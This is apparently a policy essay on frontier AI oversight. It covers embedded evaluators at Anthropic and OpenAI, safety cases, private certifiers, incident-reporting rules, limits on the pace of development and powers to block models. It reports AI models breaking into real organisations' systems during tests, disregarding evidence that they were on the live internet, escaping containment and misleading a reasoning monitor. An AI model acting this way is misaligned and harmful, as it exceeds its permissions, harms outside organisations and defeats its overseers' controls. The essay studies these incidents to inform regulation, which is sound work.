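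Companies don't choose or pay government inspectors, and can't turn them away if the inspectors have legal powers like those of the EU AI Office. But a government can stop its own inspectors from publishing their findings, as the Trump administration did with CAISI's assessments. Under the White House accord, companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but each company chooses and pays its own auditors and receives their findings. Illinois's law also lets the company choose and pay its auditor, but requires it to publish a redacted report.

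### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model alone. Apollo, which itself evaluates models, wants outside assessors to work within the companies with the same access as employees.

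Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, soon made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and uses Anthropic's equipment and offices.

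*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), reports the terms Anthropic announced for giving METR access. METR can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

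These are good terms, especially since the companies had reportedly wanted more control. Two days earlier, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant power over publication to protect trade secrets.

METR did not have the same freedom in its first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is far broader than the categories it announced in October. METR had started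 the work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. The next report should show which terms Anthropic intends to use.

METR had accepted a similar condition before, with less effect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. A right to redact may therefore look harmless until an assessor finds something commercially valuable.

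Even a parliament has struggled to obtain the material Anthropic removed from METR's report in November. The chair of the House of Commons business committee asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined on 4 December. The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked again for a confidential copy within a week. He accepted that the company could keep commercial secrets from the public, but not from a committee responsible for scrutiny. This seems right, and a law could let officials read the full text of such reports without making anyone publish it.

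OpenAI offers less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions most clearly. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

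OpenAI can also ask for redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because outsiders know least about those models. In return, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. It will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is separate from the company's management but still part of its wider organisation.

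Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits of its work.

Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people should welcome the pilot because it is voluntary, but also say plainly that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

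| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Government | Taxpayers | The law | Government |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Auditor under Illinois's law | Company | Company | The law requires an audit | Company can redact |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
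| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI | OpenAI can seek redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR and Transluce do better on payment than an ordinary auditor. Anthropic has also chosen a paid evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits paying its own evaluator is not ideal and says pooled or government funding would be better. A billion-dollar relationship is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criterion that evaluators shouldn't depend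 financially on the company they evaluate.

An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other conflicts of interest. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

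Anthropic compares embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes, so the public may learn more from METR. But bank examiners have more power. They can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot dismiss them, while Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR after a report it disliked.

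### How a safety case would work

An assessor with excellent access still needs a definite claim to check. A safety case supplies one. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and British nuclear and offshore oil operators already have to write them. For a frontier model, the process could have six steps:

1. The company makes a claim precise enough to be wrong, and says which use of the model it covers.
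2. It breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each.
3. It lists its assumptions and says what would make it withdraw the claim.
4. An assessor who can see the raw evidence tries to break the argument, by repeating tests, demanding new ones or finding another explanation for the results.
5. The company answers with more evidence, a narrower claim or stronger safeguards.
6. Someone with the authority to decide accepts the case, accepts it with conditions or refuses it, and gives reasons. The company must return if the model or its use changes.

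In August 2026, for example, Anthropic said publicly that its researchers were working much faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The claim matters because models that speed up AI research could gain dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards ready.

The evidence was an internal estimate, and its weakest point was how close it came to two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the figure just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

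METR's later measurements, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), did not settle the matter. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Leaving out the other 20% gives roughly 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with a range of 1.4 to 2.4 across the interval. This estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company's speed-up is above or below a factor of two. The index also measures how fast models improve, which is not quite the same as how fast research goes.

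In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a full safety-case system, an official would have decided whether that doubt required more safeguards. METR could only publish its disagreement, and the decision was still Anthropic's.

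Criticism can still improve a company's argument. In May, METR (2026) released its original review of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated version that covered changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies are ready for formal audits. Companies do not usually make structured claims that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model can also score well on a safety test because training taught it to pass that test. This objection applies much less to filters against virology questions, since an assessor can attack the filters and count the failures. For loss of control, a strict regulator might have to refuse almost every case, and a lenient one would mostly be accepting the company's opinion. These difficulties are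 a reason to publish more of the underlying evidence, as Cotra wants, and to start with the claims that people can test.

### Dean Ball's market for certifiers

Government could leave the checking to private bodies but control which ones may do it. Stout calls these bodies independent verification organisations. Ball (2025) proposed a detailed version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, more than a year before he joined OpenAI. His proposal draws on earlier work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

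A legislature would set up a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission would license several private bodies after checking their technical ability and independence from industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join one and which to join. Each body would audit its members once a year and certify those that met its standards.

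In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's model could not sue the developer in tort, the law of injuries and damage. A developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during internal work, so a company that feared losing control of its own models would have little extra reason to join. Ball also suggests legislators could limit the protection to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

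Ball wants several certifiers because nobody yet knows the best way to check a frontier model. Certifiers could try different methods, perhaps using AI to write tests and monitor companies continuously, and one specialising in open-weight models could develop standards to suit them. Competition would also discourage needless paperwork. Ball never proposed to do without the state, but Stout rightly replies that certifiers would still need legal power to obtain information and suspend certificates, so the scheme would reorganise state oversight more than replace it.

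### Lenient certifiers and the lesson of credit ratings

A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Stout shares this worry because companies would pay their own verifiers, and compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and could switch to another agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of them. The ratings also had legal value, because regulations let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. Ball's certificate would have legal value too, so a developer would want it even if the audit revealed very little.

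Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created an office to examine the rating agencies every year, restricted the influence of sales staff on ratings, and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security, so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final act only ordered a study of this idea, and regulators never adopted it, so the agencies' main conflict of interest remained.

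Ball proposes a different safeguard against companies shopping for a lenient certifier. If a certifier ignored its clients' failures, the commission could revoke its licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection from lawsuits. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax certifier. Ball admits this is a "blunt instrument". Suppose a lenient certifier saves a company $50 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $1 billion. The threat would deter the company only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 5%. The commission might also hesitate to strip half the industry of protection at once, particularly before any disaster had occurred.

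The commission could assign certifiers to developers instead, as the Senate wanted to do with rating agencies. Developers could still opt in, and certifiers would compete for licences by showing that they found real problems. This would reduce the price competition Ball likes, but low prices matter less than a certifier's willingness to refuse certification.

In Illinois, the imagined company with two testers and one free afternoon could pass its audit because it wrote its own plan. Ball's proposal improves on this by having certifiers write the standards. But a certifier that wanted clients could write standards that match what companies already do, and Ball would deny the commission broad power to make rules. He suggests that lawmakers could later set targets, such as a maximum number of incidents causing injury or damage. That could work for common harms, but catastrophes would be too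 rare for a count to be useful. The legislature would have to state in advance how low the certifiers' standards must keep the risk.

### Finding enough auditors

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people such audits need. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks (27.5 person-weeks) on one question at one company and held about 15 interviews. At that rate, examining four questions a year at each of the accord's six companies would take 660 person-weeks, or about 14 people working 46 weeks a year.

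Fourteen is not many, but continuous monitoring would take far more, and several competing certifiers would each need a full team. Finding people with the right skills is harder. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how an evaluation can go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. Certifiers would have to recruit from the same small, industry-linked group as government testers. METR already assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it lost access to either, that would damage a large part of the small market for outside checks.

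Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their financial interests in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from the industry. These rules are sensible, but each one makes recruitment harder. Public or pooled funding would help, because certifiers could offer good salaries without depending on any one client.

Ball also expects AI to let small teams do much more. METR's work gives some support for this, since METR used free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. But an assessor that relies on a company's own models to analyse evidence should repeat the important parts of the analysis with other tools, especially when assessing whether those models can be trusted.

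## Rules for training, testing and internal use, and the duty to report incidents

American rules on frontier AI mostly apply around the time a model is released, often after months of training, testing and internal use. In 2026 several models broke into other organisations' computers during that stage, and the public learned of the break-ins mainly because the companies chose to disclose them.

### How a model can do harm before release

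Developers now train and test many models as agents, which run code and use software tools for hours at a time. If such a model can reach the internet, it can do damage before anyone decides to release it. Tests of hacking ability are especially risky because testers often switch off the safeguards, to see what the model can do without them, and then tell it to break into something. A law that requires more testing must therefore also require better containment.

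Theft is a danger as soon as a model's weights are worth stealing, and postponing the release does not prevent it. The thief gets the model without the filters the developer would have put around it.

A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. METR's measurements suggest that AI has already made Anthropic's models improve considerably faster. If this continues, a company might build two or three generations of models before releasing one, and a rule triggered by release would not cover the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

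### Anthropic's four intrusions

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

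In one case, Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped once it concluded the target was real.

Anthropic found a fourth intrusion in August, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed the relevant records, and staff came across them only while gathering material for METR, which is investigating all four cases independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

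Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, so a law that relied on those audits would have missed it too.

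Government testers have had the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

### OpenAI's incidents and its two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its research and worked out which parts could safely resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company also attributed the slowdown to preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of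 hacking ability in its safety framework.

The second pause came in September. On the 25th, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents apparently obtained no non-public information, but that OpenAI was concerned enough to warn the agencies. Transluce said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

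Hours later OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models, though the immediate cause was a different incident. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a research model had escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, and the kill switch had failed. OpenAI later said the pause lasted from that day to 1 October. In the meantime it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

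| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the affected organisations heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three intrusions | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | From 27 July; Anthropic had not yet reached one of the three | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August | Before the September account | September |
| OpenAI, government websites | Summer 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 25 September |
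| OpenAI, escape during training | 20 September | By the start of the pause that day | Not disclosed | Late September |

Anthropic acted quickly once it knew about the first three intrusions, but it had taken longer to notice them. The two victims it could reach in July had not detected them either. Anthropic mentioned no report to a government body in its July account, and probably no AI law clearly required one. Ordinary data-breach laws would not have helped much, because they generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, and in these cases that organisation did not know anything had happened.

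### Conditions for work inside the company

California's law requires summaries of the risks of internal use, but it does not say how a company must contain or monitor a model. The EU's AI Act may regulate internal use even less. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, says that a developer's duties do not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights.

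OpenAI has proposed a stricter rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a week into the September pause. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it has yet to reach.

An agency could not sensibly approve every experiment, because a large lab runs too many and most are harmless. It could set conditions for the dangerous ones and inspect a sample. Containment is the easiest place to start. Anthropic believes that none of its four intrusions would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An inspector can check whether a computer can reach the internet without settling hard questions about a model's goals. Containment rules would also have to bind government testers like AISI and outside testing firms,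 one of which built all four of Anthropic's environments.

Isolation makes some tests less realistic, so a tester might deliberately give a model internet access. A rule could allow this if someone watches the model throughout the test and can stop it.

Monitoring models effectively is difficult. Anthropic tested its monitoring systems on the records of the three intrusions it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. Both systems would satisfy a law that only required companies to monitor their models.

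The time allowed for stopping a model also matters. Under OpenAI's August procedures, as Fortune (2026) describes them, the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff must pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That is fast compared with most safety rules, but the malicious software that Mythos 5 published was online for only about an hour. By November OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or a monitor takes to notice the problem. After the failure in September, a regulator would be right to ask for regular drills.

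These precautions are affordable, but they add a noticeable expense. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A company that skipped monitoring could do more research with the same chips, which is a good reason to require it of every frontier developer.

### What an incident-reporting duty has to specify

A law that requires reports of "serious incidents" also has to specify which events count, whether near misses are included, how soon a report is due and who receives it. It must then set out who investigates, what stays confidential and what the public eventually learns. The table compares California's law and the European rules with those for American aviation, where regulators have had decades to work out these details.

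| | California | European Union | American aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model of its developer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Accidents, and a list of serious failures even if nobody is hurt |
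| Near misses | Only under the clause on deception | Only as background to a serious incident | Some are on the mandatory list; NASA collects others voluntarily |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Under the code of practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Immediate notice, then a written report within 10 days of an accident |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National Transportation Safety Board |
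| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets | NASA removes names from voluntary reports |
| Investigation | The law names no investigator | The company looks for the cause; the AI Office can demand documents | The board investigates |
| Publication | Yearly summary without company names | No general duty to publish reports | The board publishes its findings and the probable cause |

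Under California's rules, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the intrusion by Mythos 5. No one is known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that the law associates with a catastrophe. Only the clause on deception applies without actual harm. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and Anthropic found no such deception.

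New York's law, the RAISE Act, will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in January 2027, but it lists much the same events, so it would probably require the same reports, only sooner. The version the legislature first passed was broader. It covered cases where a model acted without a user's request or a developer's controls critically failed, if the event gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Mythos 5's intrusion would have had a good chance of qualifying.

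It is less certain whether European rules required Anthropic to report the intrusion. The code of practice, which Anthropic signed, gives a company five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic identified the intrusion on 24 July, so the deadline would have been 29 July, a day before it told the public. But the act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, and Anthropic could argue that stolen credentials and access to a security firm's database did not meet that definition. It could also argue that the act did not cover a test inside the company. In any case, the AI Office could not yet have fined Anthropic for waiting.

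Aviation rules require immediate notice of certain incidents, such as the failure of an aircraft's flight controls. A similar rule for AI would list the escape itself, and Anthropic would have had to notify an independent board at once. The board would have investigated the cause, so the public would not have depended on Anthropic to correct its first explanation. To its credit, Anthropic did correct that explanation and brought in METR, but no law required it to do either.

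None of these deadlines would have made Anthropic find the intrusions sooner, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A reporting law therefore also needs to require companies to keep records of dangerous tests and search them promptly. Publishing incident reports can also help other companies notice their own incidents. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and a confidential report to a state office would probably not have prompted that search.

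The strongest objection to including near misses is that an agency would receive too many reports to handle. The first stage of Anthropic's largest search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, nearly all of which turned out to be unimportant. The law could limit reports to confirmed events: a model entering a system without permission, leaving its test environment or disabling a safeguard, or the theft of a model's weights. Companies could report lesser failures in monthly batches.

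AI companies might still hide embarrassing incidents. In aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, though not for an accident or a crime. A similar promise would encourage AI companies to report near misses. But removing names from the reports would protect companies less than it protects pilots, because there are thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company was involved. An AI agency might therefore do better to publish the lesson from a near miss quickly and withhold the details until the companies affected have fixed the flaw.

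### Limits on the pace of development

Some people in the industry doubt that containment and reporting are enough if models improve faster than researchers learn to control them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic's September assessment also supports pacing, a coordinated slowing of frontier development so that safety research can keep up.

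The proposed SAFE AI Act has a clause on capability growth and human oversight. To enforce any legal link between the two, officials would need a way to measure each.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

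It does suggest a measure, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The tester gives the model a passage one token at a time and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a log-perplexity of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better. Testers can measure perplexity after pre-training, before the company turns the model into a product.

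Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores for 13 models. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. A compute threshold could miss much of an acceleration like this if it came from better training methods. Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which seems about right.

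Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected to basing a limit on this one. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on it to push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

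Good evidence supports his first objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on perplexity would not restrict. Reinforcement learning can also teach models to optimize for scores, so a limit that encouraged more of it might slow progress and still increase the danger. Pachocki had acknowledged this gap and wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

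A more awkward problem is that companies could game the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite and no limit would restrict it. An auditor would spot that at once, but a company could be subtler. Suppose the model with a perplexity of 4 gave 1% of the test's tokens a probability of one in a trillion. Its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.26, which would hide more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, though the model might be just as useful for most work. Auditors would have to see the training data and methods to find such tricks, and they might disagree with the company about whether an unusual method was a trick.

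Under a limit on perplexity, researchers would also go on inventing better training methods that their company could not use. Once the limit was lifted, or if someone broke it or stole the methods, models could improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods as well. They still favour the simple version of Pachocki's idea, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would allow more time and others could improve the standard later. Their argument is persuasive if companies use the time to improve safeguards, but a limit alone would not make them do so.

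There is no agreed measure of human oversight. Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A regulator could test this by having outsiders plant examples of sabotage among a model's ordinary work and counting how many the company's monitors catch. The company might be allowed to proceed if they caught 99%, but would have to wait if they caught only 60%. The test would have to include models that produce persuasive justifications for their actions, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

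Even a good measure would not solve the problem of competition. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement with rivals might be difficult. Altman and Brockman say their September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

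OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop without being forced to, but both followed incidents that had alarmed the company, and each lasted two weeks or less. A limit meant to hold until oversight improved could last many months, and every lab near the frontier would have a growing reason to leave the agreement. Rivals that agreed to hold back their products might also face antitrust questions. A statute could answer those questions and bind the reluctant companies. But days before he signed the September accord, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

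## Powers to block, limit or withdraw a model

A government with the legal power to stop a dangerous model can do so whether or not developers agree among themselves to slow down. This power can take several forms, which differ mainly in who has to prove their case and what happens if the authority doesn't decide in time.

### Five powers and their defaults

The table's examples come from American drug law because it already contains the five powers that people propose for AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers most of that law.

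| Power | Who has to prove their case | If the authority misses its deadline | Example from drug law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The company | The law must choose: the product stays off the market, or the company may go ahead | A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it |
| Time-limited hold | The authority | The company may go ahead | Trials on people may start 30 days after a company files its plans, unless the FDA objects |
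| Conditions on access | The authority to impose them, the company to have them lifted | The conditions continue or lapse, as the law provides | Thalidomide came back in 1998 with strict controls on who could get it |
| Emergency halt | The authority, but only after it has acted | The order should expire | In 1977 the health secretary suspended phenformin, a diabetes drug, without waiting for a hearing |
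| Withdrawal after release | The authority, with full evidence | The product stays on sale | The FDA proposed to withdraw Makena, a drug against premature birth, in 2020 and did so in 2023 |

If nobody can say how dangerous the imagined virology model is, an approval system keeps it off the market, while a hold lets the company release it.

Under both an approval requirement and a temporary hold, a company submits its model and waits for the agency to review it. If the agency misses its deadline, the company can release the model under a hold but must keep waiting under an approval requirement. A statute that requires approval but lets the company go ahead when the agency is late therefore creates only a hold, and an agency with too few testers will often be late.

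Conditions on access deserve more attention than they get. An authority could let the company release the virology model but restrict its advanced biology functions to vetted laboratories until the filters withstand a serious attempt to bypass them. Most customers would hardly notice. But officials gain little by lifting the conditions, which might stay in place after they are no longer needed, so the law should set a date for reviewing them.

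An emergency halt is the only one of the five powers that could work quickly enough to respond to incidents like the break-ins of 2026. It is best suited to training and internal use, where an unnecessary halt does fairly little harm because engineers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. Switching off a model that hospitals rely on could itself hurt people, so officials would need to know about such customers beforehand.

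Withdrawing a model is slow partly because many businesses will have built products on it by then. A temporary halt can stay in place for the months that a proper hearing takes.

### The bills before Congress

Three American bills would put some of these powers into law. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff announced his MONITOR Act a day later, which Targeted News Service also reported. The third bill is Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, whose original version went to two House committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

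According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and set up a system for evaluating advanced models. The table is based on their comparison.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
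| Standard | Safety standards that the government sets | The developer must obtain approval | No binding federal standard |
| Power over release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | The government can block a dangerous model |

If officials did nothing, MONITOR would keep the imagined model off the market, while FRONTIER would presumably let the company release it. Under SAFE, which falls somewhere between the two, the company would have to meet a standard, and government testers would examine the model before the company's own engineers could use it. Neither of the other bills seems to require such testing before internal use. The SAFE draft also covers the pace of development and developers' liability.

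Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present practice. That would be an improvement if the statute published the criteria, since the present practice has no published criteria. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Relying on private organisations, as he proposes, would spare the government some hiring, but he would have to address the conflicts of interest that arise when companies choose their own monitors.

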